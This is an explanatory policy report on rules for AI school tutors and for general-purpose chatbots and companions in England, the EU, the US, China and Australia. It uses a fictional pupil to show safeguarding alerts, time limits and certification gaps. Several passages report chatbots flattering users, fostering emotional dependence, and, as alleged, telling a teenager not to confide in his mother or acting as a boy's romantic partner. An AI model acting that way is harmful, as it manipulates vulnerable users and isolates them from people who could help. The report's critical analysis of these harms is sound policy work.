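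The department does not want products to seem like people. Products should avoid phrases such as "I think", and should not have a name or character that suggests a person, except in short role-plays such as language practice. They should not invite pupils to talk about their feelings. They should suggest breaks and have a time limit that pupils can't bypass, though the standards don't set its length. They also should not flatter pupils, sound more confident than the evidence justifies, make pupils feel guilty or tell them their classmates have already finished.

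### From an algebra question to a disclosure

Maya is a fictional 13-year-old whose school has bought a maths tutor that meets the standards. The supplier could not activate it until the school had given contact details for its designated safeguarding lead. The table shows what happens to her over one evening.

| Maya | The tutor | Her teacher sees | The safeguarding lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes in 3*x* + 7 = 22 and asks for the answer | Asks what she could do to both sides first | One request to hand over the work | Has nothing to do |
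| Subtracts 7, then gets stuck at 3*x* = 15 | Gives a hint, and confirms her answer of 5 without gushing | How long she worked | Has nothing to do |
| Writes that she is stupid and everyone hates her | Suggests talking to a friend, parent or teacher, and links to a support page | That she shared something personal, but not her words | Hears about it if such messages form a worrying pattern |
| Returns at 10.40 pm, says she doesn't want to be alive and asks it to tell nobody | Gives crisis contacts, urges her to tell an adult and alerts the school | Nothing, unless the lead tells them | Must make sure she is safe and decide what help she needs |

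The third message is the hardest for the supplier to plan for. The standards call for language that is "non-validating and non-pathologising". Presumably, the tutor shouldn't agree that everyone hates Maya or tell her she has depression. But a supplier could also take the wording to mean the tutor shouldn't acknowledge that she is upset, which would seem cold. OpenAI's published reply to a user who thought aircraft were stealing their thoughts shows that a chatbot can acknowledge a fear without endorsing the belief behind it.

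The time limit could also shut pupils out when they most need help. When a pupil reaches the limit, the tutor should end the session and block further use until a teacher or administrator resets it. The standards make no exception for a pupil in crisis, so the tutor might lock Maya out just as she writes her last message. A careful supplier would at least show the crisis contacts on the blocked screen and still send the alert.

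It is also unclear whether the tutor should tell Maya that it has alerted the school. It probably should, because she has asked for secrecy and will find out the next day. The standards also refer suppliers to the data protection regulator's code for children, under which a service should tell children clearly when it is monitoring them.

### What the safeguarding lead must do

The school's response to the alert depends on *Keeping children safe in education*, the Department for Education's child protection guidance for schools and colleges in England. Schools have a legal duty to take this statutory guidance into account, and the current edition took effect on 1 September 2026. It binds the school, not the supplier, so the school remains responsible for Maya's safety even if a fault in the tutor prevents the alert from arriving.

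The lead should talk to Maya, check whether the school has earlier concerns on file and decide what support Maya needs. The school may be able to provide it, or the lead may refer Maya to local services or children's social care. If Maya is in immediate danger, the lead contacts social care or the police at once. The lead would normally tell Maya's parents, unless this would put Maya at greater risk, and has to record what she decided and why.

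Schools must have a safeguarding lead or deputy available during school hours in term time, but Maya wrote at 10.40 pm. Under the standards, an urgent alert should arrive "within an agreed timescale", so the school and the supplier must settle who reads alerts at night and during the six-week summer holiday. If the school can't find anyone to read them, it could switch the tutor off at those times. If the tutor stays on, it should tell pupils that staff might not see a message until morning, and give them a number that someone will answer.

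The 2026 edition makes two changes that affect chatbots. All staff must now read the first part of the guidance, according to *KCSIE 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. Staff who did not work directly with children could previously read a shorter version, including a technician who might be the first to see a chatbot's reports. Schools must also review their filtering and monitoring every year, according to *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) by SWGfL, an online safety charity. The review would be a good time to send the tutor a test disclosure and check whether the alert reaches the current safeguarding lead or a former one.

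### How does a school know that a product complies?

Assurance rests mostly on suppliers' own claims that they meet the Department for Education (DfE) standards. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI software for teachers, published a table showing how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer helped the DfE develop the standards, so they know them well, but they are also judging their own product. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides lesson materials, claims to exceed the standards in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, which covers tools including a lesson-planning assistant called Aila. Both organisations mainly serve teachers, so the hardest standards, such as detecting a pupil's distress, have little bearing on these claims.

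Suppliers are also responsible for technology they did not make. If a company sells a school a tutor that runs on a model from OpenAI or Google, that company has to make sure the model meets the standards, and it should test each new version before releasing it.

In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the EDDS Institute argued that certification and purchasing schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave. Suppliers should still publish a plan for monitoring the product's effects on children's development, records of expert oversight and a protocol for mental health crises. A school can ask for all three, and a supplier that can't produce them probably hasn't done the work behind them.

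Schools can also run their own tests on the tutor. A teacher can paste in some homework and see within a few minutes whether the tutor gives the answer away. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a tutor misses one disclosure in ten, a school that sends five test disclosures has a 59% chance of seeing no failure. With 50 the chance falls to 0.5%, but few schools would have time to write that many, and having thousands of schools test the same product separately would be wasteful.

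The University of Oxford is working with the department on examples that show what the standards mean in practice. Its *Call for Submissions* invited imagined scenarios, conversations and product ideas. These could settle questions such as whether "non-validating" language may acknowledge a pupil's feelings. They would help honest suppliers understand the standards but would not show whether any real product meets them.

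Students helped to shape the standards too. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, writes that many of the January changes reflect a consultation called "GenAI in Education: Have Your Say". He suspects that many tools in schools do not yet meet the new sections. Students' support makes the rules more legitimate and may make pupils more willing to accept them, but it isn't evidence that a particular rule works.

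### Plans for certification

The UK government was slow to commit to independent checks. During a debate on a schools bill, it rejected amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology, and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. 5Rights campaigns for children's rights online and wanted enforceable rules.

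By October 2026 the government had decided to consult on a certification scheme for ed tech. Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reports that a government-funded pilot found schools had a "persistent challenge" in working out which products met their needs. The consultation opened on 10 November. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, explains that the department would run the scheme itself, that certification would focus on safety and that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few suppliers volunteered. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) adds that the proposals cover AI tutors and would require companies to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm".

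The scheme's value will depend on how the certifiers check the tutors. If they only read suppliers' documents, schools will learn little that they couldn't have found out by asking. If they send each tutor hundreds of test messages, they could find failures that a school would miss. They would also have to repeat the tests when the underlying model changes, or a certificate might describe a version that pupils stopped using months ago.

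The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits the filters that schools use to block harmful websites. Powell, in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, warns that accreditation "is not a guarantee" and doesn't cover monitoring, so schools still have to test what they buy. The NHS addresses this by requiring both the supplier and the NHS organisation to write a safety case. A similar rule for schools would require someone to decide who reads alerts at night, but small primary schools don't have the safety staff that hospitals have.

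The department also has an interest in the result, because it wants AI tutors in schools. In June 2026 the government chose six British companies to help develop them (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026). It hopes the AI tutors will help disadvantaged pupils, but human tutors fear that the AI tutors will lack oversight (Kenney, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, 2026). Human tutors have jobs to protect, but their concern is reasonable. In the British trial of Google's LearnLM, a qualified person checked every message before the pupil saw it, which the standards don't require. If the new tutors go through the certification scheme, the department will be judging products it commissioned against standards it wrote, so an outside certifier would be more convincing.

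Ministers have given inconsistent messages about chatbots in schools. On 17 November, Tes ran the headline *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026), about the education minister Paul Waugh. He presumably meant general-purpose chatbots, since his department had proposed a way to certify AI tutors a week earlier.

### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States took the simpler approach of restricting pupils' use of generative AI. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, which take children up to about 14, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week.

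A ban costs little and spares schools from judging suppliers' claims. It also fits the evidence on young children, because hardly any good studies cover those under 11. That argument is much weaker for a 17-year-old, so New York's age limit is easier to defend than a moratorium for everyone.

Neither district can stop Maya from using an ordinary chatbot at home, where it may give her the answer to the equation and nobody at school will hear about her last message. Providing a school tutor may not prevent this, because a pupil who finds its questions annoying, or knows that it alerts staff, can open ChatGPT instead. The case for a supervised tutor therefore depends on how many pupils would choose it over the alternatives, which nobody seems to have measured.

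### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI in education according to what it does. Systems are high-risk if they decide who is admitted to a school, assess what pupils have learned (including when the results are used to steer their learning), judge what level of education suits someone, or watch for cheating in tests. A chatbot tutor that marks a pupil's algebra and chooses the next topic would probably be high-risk, while one that only explains equations probably wouldn't.

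Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. In education, makers assess their own compliance, much as suppliers do in England, but EU authorities can demand to see the records and fine makers that break the rules.

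Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The ban doesn't cover written words, so an AI tutor in Dublin could still look for distress in what Maya types, which the English standards call for.

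The maker of a tutor that checked a pupil's voice for distress would have to rely on the EU's safety exception, which the guidelines interpret narrowly. In England, by contrast, products should look for negative cues in "language or behaviour". A supplier that took "behaviour" to include typing rhythm might build a tutor that complied in England but was illegal in the EU.

Text that reveals a child's mental health is sensitive data under both UK and EU data protection law. UK law has a specific provision for using such data to safeguard children, and the Department for Education directs suppliers to it.

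### Surveillance and false alerts

A product that meets the standards records everything pupils write, measures how long they use it and reports how much each of them shares about their feelings. Maya might reasonably feel spied on while doing her maths homework, and she might then say nothing to the tutor when she most needs help.

The standards address part of this. Teachers see patterns rather than pupils' words, only authorised staff have access, and suppliers should store as little as they can. Schools in England have also had a duty to filter and monitor internet use since 2016, so pupils' school accounts were already not fully private. But the department expects reports on every learner's engagement, including the great majority who give no cause for concern. Giving staff emotional information only about pupils who show signs of risk would protect privacy better and probably lose little.

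Most alerts will be false, as they were in the earlier example of a school with 1,000 pupils, even though that detector looked only for pupils in crisis. The standards list much broader signs, including negative language, a mention of depression and a sudden increase in use at night. A pupil could trigger an alert by writing about Ophelia's death in *Hamlet* or revising late before an exam. A false alert takes up staff time, and can also lead to an awkward interview and a pupil who no longer trusts the school.

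The standards call for tiered responses. A weak sign may prompt just a link to a support page, while an explicit statement such as Maya's last message goes to the safeguarding lead. This works only if the supplier sets the threshold sensibly, so certifiers should test for both excessive alerts and missed disclosures.

The same problem affects reports of offloading. A pupil may appear to have copied an answer when she drafted it in another program and pasted it in, or when she accepted long suggestions because a disability makes typing painful. A teacher should treat such a report as a reason to ask how the pupil worked, not as proof of cheating.

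### Workload

Suppose a maths teacher has 150 pupils who each use the tutor twice a week. Spending 20 seconds on each session report would take 100 minutes a week. If the software picked out the 5% of sessions that most needed attention, the teacher could spend two minutes on each and finish in half an hour. The standards say that reports on blocked content should not burden staff too much, and the same principle should apply to other reports.

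The safeguarding lead's work is harder to reduce, because a person has to decide what to do about each serious alert. In many schools the lead also teaches or runs the school. Some of this work is worthwhile because it comes from finding pupils who needed help. Powell argues that schools need more support, "not just more expectations". A school without enough staff to follow up alerts should be cautious about buying a product that produces them.

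### Rules that run ahead of the evidence

The department describes its standards on cognitive and emotional development as a minimum that it may change as research becomes available. Some already look doubtful. For example, the department says products should not show complete worked examples by default, but John Sweller and Graham Cooper found in 1985 that pupils learning algebra solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors after studying worked examples than after practice alone. A beginner like Maya might learn more from seeing one equation solved before she tries another.

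The rule is easier to defend for homework, because pupils can copy answers without reading them and a teacher can still show worked examples in class. It would be better still if the tutor could solve a similar equation and leave Maya to solve hers. But the standards allow exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing what a pupil already knows, so it isn't clear that a supplier could offer this.

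The experiments on human-like design give only mixed support to the rule against "I". The rule could do some harm by excluding warnings such as "I'm not sure, but", which can make people more cautious about wrong answers. Otherwise, pupils probably lose little if the tutor avoids "I", because a plainer style did not make a chatbot less helpful to adults. It would be sensible to keep the rule but allow "I" in expressions of doubt.

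Time limits and reminders about human relationships are supported by even less evidence, and no trial has shown how many minutes with a tutor are too many. Waiting for proof is also risky, since pupils are using these products now. In June 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds research for English schools, opened a £2.5 million fund to study how AI affects learning, including whether pupils are offloading their thinking. It described an "urgent evidence gap" (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). Schools could help to fill this gap if suppliers varied one rule at a time, such as when the tutor shows a full solution, and compared how pupils did on later tests without the tutor.

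## What rules cover general-purpose assistants and companions?

Maya, the fictional 13-year-old in the previous section, has a school maths tutor that alerts staff when she is in danger. If she does her homework on ordinary ChatGPT instead, neither the English school standards nor medical device law applies, because OpenAI doesn't sell it as a school product or a medical device. The same is true of most assistants that people ask about algebra, rashes and loneliness. That leaves general online safety law and a few new rules on AI companions.

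### Which chatbots does the Online Safety Act cover?

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social media and search engines. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users share content with each other, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that meets none of these conditions is outside the Act, even if many children use it.

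These tests have little to do with how much harm a chatbot can do. ChatGPT probably comes within the Act because it can search the web, while a companion app that only talks to its user may not, even if that person spends four hours a day on it. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, a companion service with between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), the investigation concerned age checks for pornographic material, not how the service's characters treated lonely users.

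The government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that are popular with children. Their makers must deal with illegal content, such as encouragement of suicide, and with content harmful to children, such as instructions for an eating disorder. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT advised him not to confide in his mother, but that advice would probably not fall into either category on its own.

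Ministers are now trying to regulate the chatbots that existing law doesn't cover. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave them the power to do so, and on 8 December they opened a consultation on how to use it. According to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from DCMS, the department now responsible for online safety, the consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and regulations will follow later that year. Ofcom could then fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the proposals cover only illegal content, so they would not stop a chatbot from making a child dependent on it.

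Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), dated 24 November, looks at how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. The paper creates no duties, and Ofcom can act only on harms that the Act covers.

### The UK plan on "intimate functionalities"

On 15 June 2026 the UK government announced a ban on social media for under-16s and new limits on chatbots. "Romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or role-play, would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. The technology department (DSIT) says in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) that "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots would also be restricted for under-18s.

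DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says that general-purpose chatbots will not have to check every user's age. Users will have to prove they are over 18 only to reach features that enable sexually explicit interaction. These rules would still allow a chatbot to call a 14-year-old its best friend and ask him not to leave.

A second document in July, also called *Growing up in the online world* (2026), goes further. Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on all users under 18, and experts will advise on their length and frequency. The government will also act on chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, and may ban children from some of them if other measures fail. In its consultation, 80% of those who answered the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. People chose whether to respond, so this figure doesn't measure concern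 in the country as a whole.

The breaks would apply to Maya on an ordinary assistant only if it had identified her as a child. Makers of general-purpose chatbots won't have to check everyone's age, so they may have to estimate it from how people write, as OpenAI does now. A compulsory break could also come at the wrong moment, as a school tutor's time limit could, unless the regulations exempt users in crisis.

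None of this seems to be in force yet. Ministers put the first regulations before Parliament on 8 December. *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these regulations concern social media and should apply from 26 May 2027. The government has promised further regulations by July 2027 and says that regulations will also define which chatbots the new measures cover.

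### Is romance the main danger?

Andrew McStay, who co-led the Bangor survey, argues that the government is regulating companions "as though the danger to teenagers were romance". The teenagers in his survey mostly used ChatGPT, and mostly for advice. He adds that two-thirds said AI had no effect on their friendships, while 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with it. He worries about lonely teenagers whose chatbots tell them that nobody else understands them, which can happen without any sexual content.

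He also points out that nobody has defined an "intimate functionality". A definition that covers only sexual role-play will miss the assistant a teenager confides in. If it covers all emotional support, lawmakers will have to specify which kinds of warmth are acceptable, and a company with good lawyers may be able to argue that its product falls just outside the definition.

McStay's survey is good evidence that a rule about romance would miss most teenage use, but less common uses can still be the most harmful. Romantic and sexual sites receive an estimated 44% of UK visits to AI companion platforms, compared with 30% worldwide, though many of the visitors are presumably adults. Sewell Setzer's mother alleged that a chatbot character had acted as his romantic partner. The Oxford researchers Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues call the new age limit reasonable but say it addresses only a small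 part of the risks. That seems right, and the limit would do more good if rules also covered ordinary assistants.

### What other companion laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, California's SB 243 in January 2026, and the Australian codes that cover companion chatbots in March 2026. The table compares these rules, as first adopted, with the draft rules on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

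| | California | New York | Australia | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say it is AI if users could be misled; remind known minors every three hours | Remind all users at the start and every three hours | Not the focus | Say it is AI; prompt a break after two hours |
| Crisis protocol | Refer users to crisis services | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users | Keep self-harm material from children | A person takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
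| Age checks | None | None | Required for higher-risk services | Identify minors and give them a separate mode |
| Manipulative design | No general limit | No limit | Not the focus | No emotional manipulation or designing for dependence |
| Reporting | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | None | To the regulator on request | Safety assessments for large services |
| Right to sue under the law | Yes, for people it harms | No; the state enforces it | No; the regulator enforces it | None specified |

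The American laws rely mostly on disclosure to users. McStay describes New York's reminder as a statement that the program can't feel human emotion, which most of the teenagers in his survey already knew. Knowing this doesn't always prevent attachment, either. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts* (2025), a Cambridge comment piece, quotes a user in a relationship with a chatbot who said, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

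Crisis protocols are more useful, but in California and New York a company can comply by giving the user a helpline number. ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help, but nobody who could have acted found out. Only the Chinese draft would require companies to tell someone. California's right to sue could matter more than its reminders, because it lets families sue under the companion law itself and gives companies a financial reason to keep their protocols working. The yearly figures will show how often chatbots refer people to crisis services, but not whether those people called.

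Whether these laws cover a homework assistant depends on their definitions. California's law covers chatbots *capable* of meeting a person's social needs and sustaining a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service, so it probably covers ChatGPT. New York's law covers systems *designed* to simulate a lasting human-like relationship and exempts those designed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant has more room to argue that it isn't covered.

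The European Commission proposed a broader approach, the Kids Act, in September 2026. It would bar chatbots and assistants from acting as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, but it still needs the approval of the EU's legislature. Current EU law has gaps much like Britain's. Goutbeek (2026) explains in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that the Commission has been considering whether to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine. That would impose strict duties on its search function but not on the conversations in which people confide. The EU's AI Act bans purposeful manipulation, but purpose is hard to prove when flattery emerges from training rather than being written into the program.

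In the United States, federal proposals include the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, and the CHATBOT Act, which was before Congress in July 2026. Neither seems to have become law. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

### Weak and strong empathy

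A technical standard may help lawmakers define what they want to restrict. In June 2026, the international engineering body IEEE published IEEE 7014.1-2026, which covers general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user. McStay chaired the group that wrote it.

The standard distinguishes between weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy means sensing a person's emotional state and responding to it, without feeling anything. Strong empathy, the human kind, adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility for the other person. A chatbot that replies "That sounds exhausting, do you want to talk it through?" shows weak empathy. If it says "I've been worried about you all day", it claims strong empathy. The standard calls this "emulated empathy", and McStay proposes it as the definition of an intimate functionality. Under this definition, intimacy depends on how a product is designed, so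 even an assistant sold for spreadsheet work can have intimate functionality.

The subjects of the standard's 29 recommendations include sycophancy, emotional entanglement and child protection. A company following them would explain weak empathy when someone first uses the product, repeat the explanation during long sessions, label simulated support on the screen, look for early signs of dependence and direct distressed users to people who can help. The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator or buyer requires them.

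An examiner can test for this distinction by counting how often a chatbot claims to feel something. It is less certain that the distinction identifies the cause of over-reliance. Claiming to share users' feelings didn't raise trust in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, so a company could remove every such claim and still keep most of its users' trust. The rule would still prevent deception and might reduce attachment.

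### Label, design or use?

Suppose Maya has used a general-purpose assistant for homework since September, and one night in November she tells it that she doesn't want to be alive. Lawmakers could make any duty the company has to her depend on its marketing, the assistant's design or the way people use it.

Rules based on how a chatbot is marketed are the easiest to enforce, because a regulator only has to read the advertisements, but they would not cover Maya. Goutbeek notes that many people who come to treat a chatbot as a therapist or partner began by using it for practical tasks, so no label would have warned them or their parents.

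Design rules would cover her because they apply to any product with the feature. They could ban an assistant from claiming to love her or making her feel guilty when she tries to leave, and a regulator could test for both without reading anyone's messages. But Kirk and colleagues found that confiding in a chatbot can itself increase reliance, so design is only part of the problem. Even if the assistant were cool and truthful and claimed no feelings, there could still be no person who knows about Maya.

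Goutbeek would base duties on "observable use patterns rather than product marketing". A company whose product people use for emotional support would have to involve clinicians, monitor outcomes and direct users to professional care. To avoid these duties, it would have to discourage such use. This approach fits Maya's case best, although discouraging use could be dangerous if it meant the assistant turned her away.

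The threshold should take into account the number of attached users as well as their percentage. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened attachment. If duties began when 1% of users were attached, the law would cover a companion app with 100,000 users, half of them attached, but not ChatGPT, which has 24 times as many attached users. Regulators would also need the power to make companies measure use, since a company that expects new duties has little reason to do so voluntarily.

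The best combination for Maya would give companies duties based on how people actually use their chatbots, and set out some of those duties in design rules. Every chatbot that children can reach should also have a crisis protocol, because a child may disclose something dangerous even to one that nobody else confides in.

Someone then has to check compliance. Goutbeek suggests a public rating scheme like Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997. In real crashes, the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower for five-star cars than for two-star cars, and Rover stopped making one model after it received a single star. Parents have little independent information about chatbots, so they could use such ratings now. But nobody has yet compared a chatbot's test scores with what happened to its users.

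### Free speech, privacy and access

In the United States, a law that limits what a chatbot may say must comply with the constitutional protection of speech. Character Technologies has already used that protection as a defence in court. A required notice or crisis protocol is probably easier to defend than a ban on companionship, which also limits what teenagers may read. On behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the federal bill would impose the same approach on families with very different needs.

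Privacy is a problem for both age checks and use-based rules. Smalley reports that on 8 December the UK's data protection regulator published reviews of 14 age-check providers and said that checking ages need not threaten privacy. But children can evade the checks. DSIT cites research by Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted doing so, most often by giving a false date of birth.

Rules based on how people use a product raise the question of who reads their conversations. A regulator can learn about use from surveys or company totals without seeing anyone's messages. A crisis protocol is more intrusive because software has to scan every message for signs of danger. The Chinese draft would protect a suicidal user best, but it would also bring a stranger into the conversation and notify a guardian, who may be the person a child fears.

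The objection that rules reduce access is strongest against outright bans. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots from minors, saying that the state could not prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". Amelia, a 15-year-old with dyslexia whom DSIT quotes, said that without a chatbot she would "probably struggle quite a lot". Ambrose, who works for a think tank partly funded by technology companies, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, a targeted approach that would let Amelia keep her help with reading.

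Limits on advertising raise a similar problem, because advertising can pay for free access. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans for advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Goutbeek would bar them from products used for emotional support, because a company paid by advertisers gains from longer and more intimate conversations. He answers the objection about access by arguing that tools that work should go through medical approval, and that losing free access to tools that don't work is no injustice. But some people get modest comfort from a chatbot that would never qualify as a treatment, and those who can't pay would lose it. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, proposes banning only undisclosed promotion within companion-like conversations, which would still let companies fund free services with labelled advertisements.
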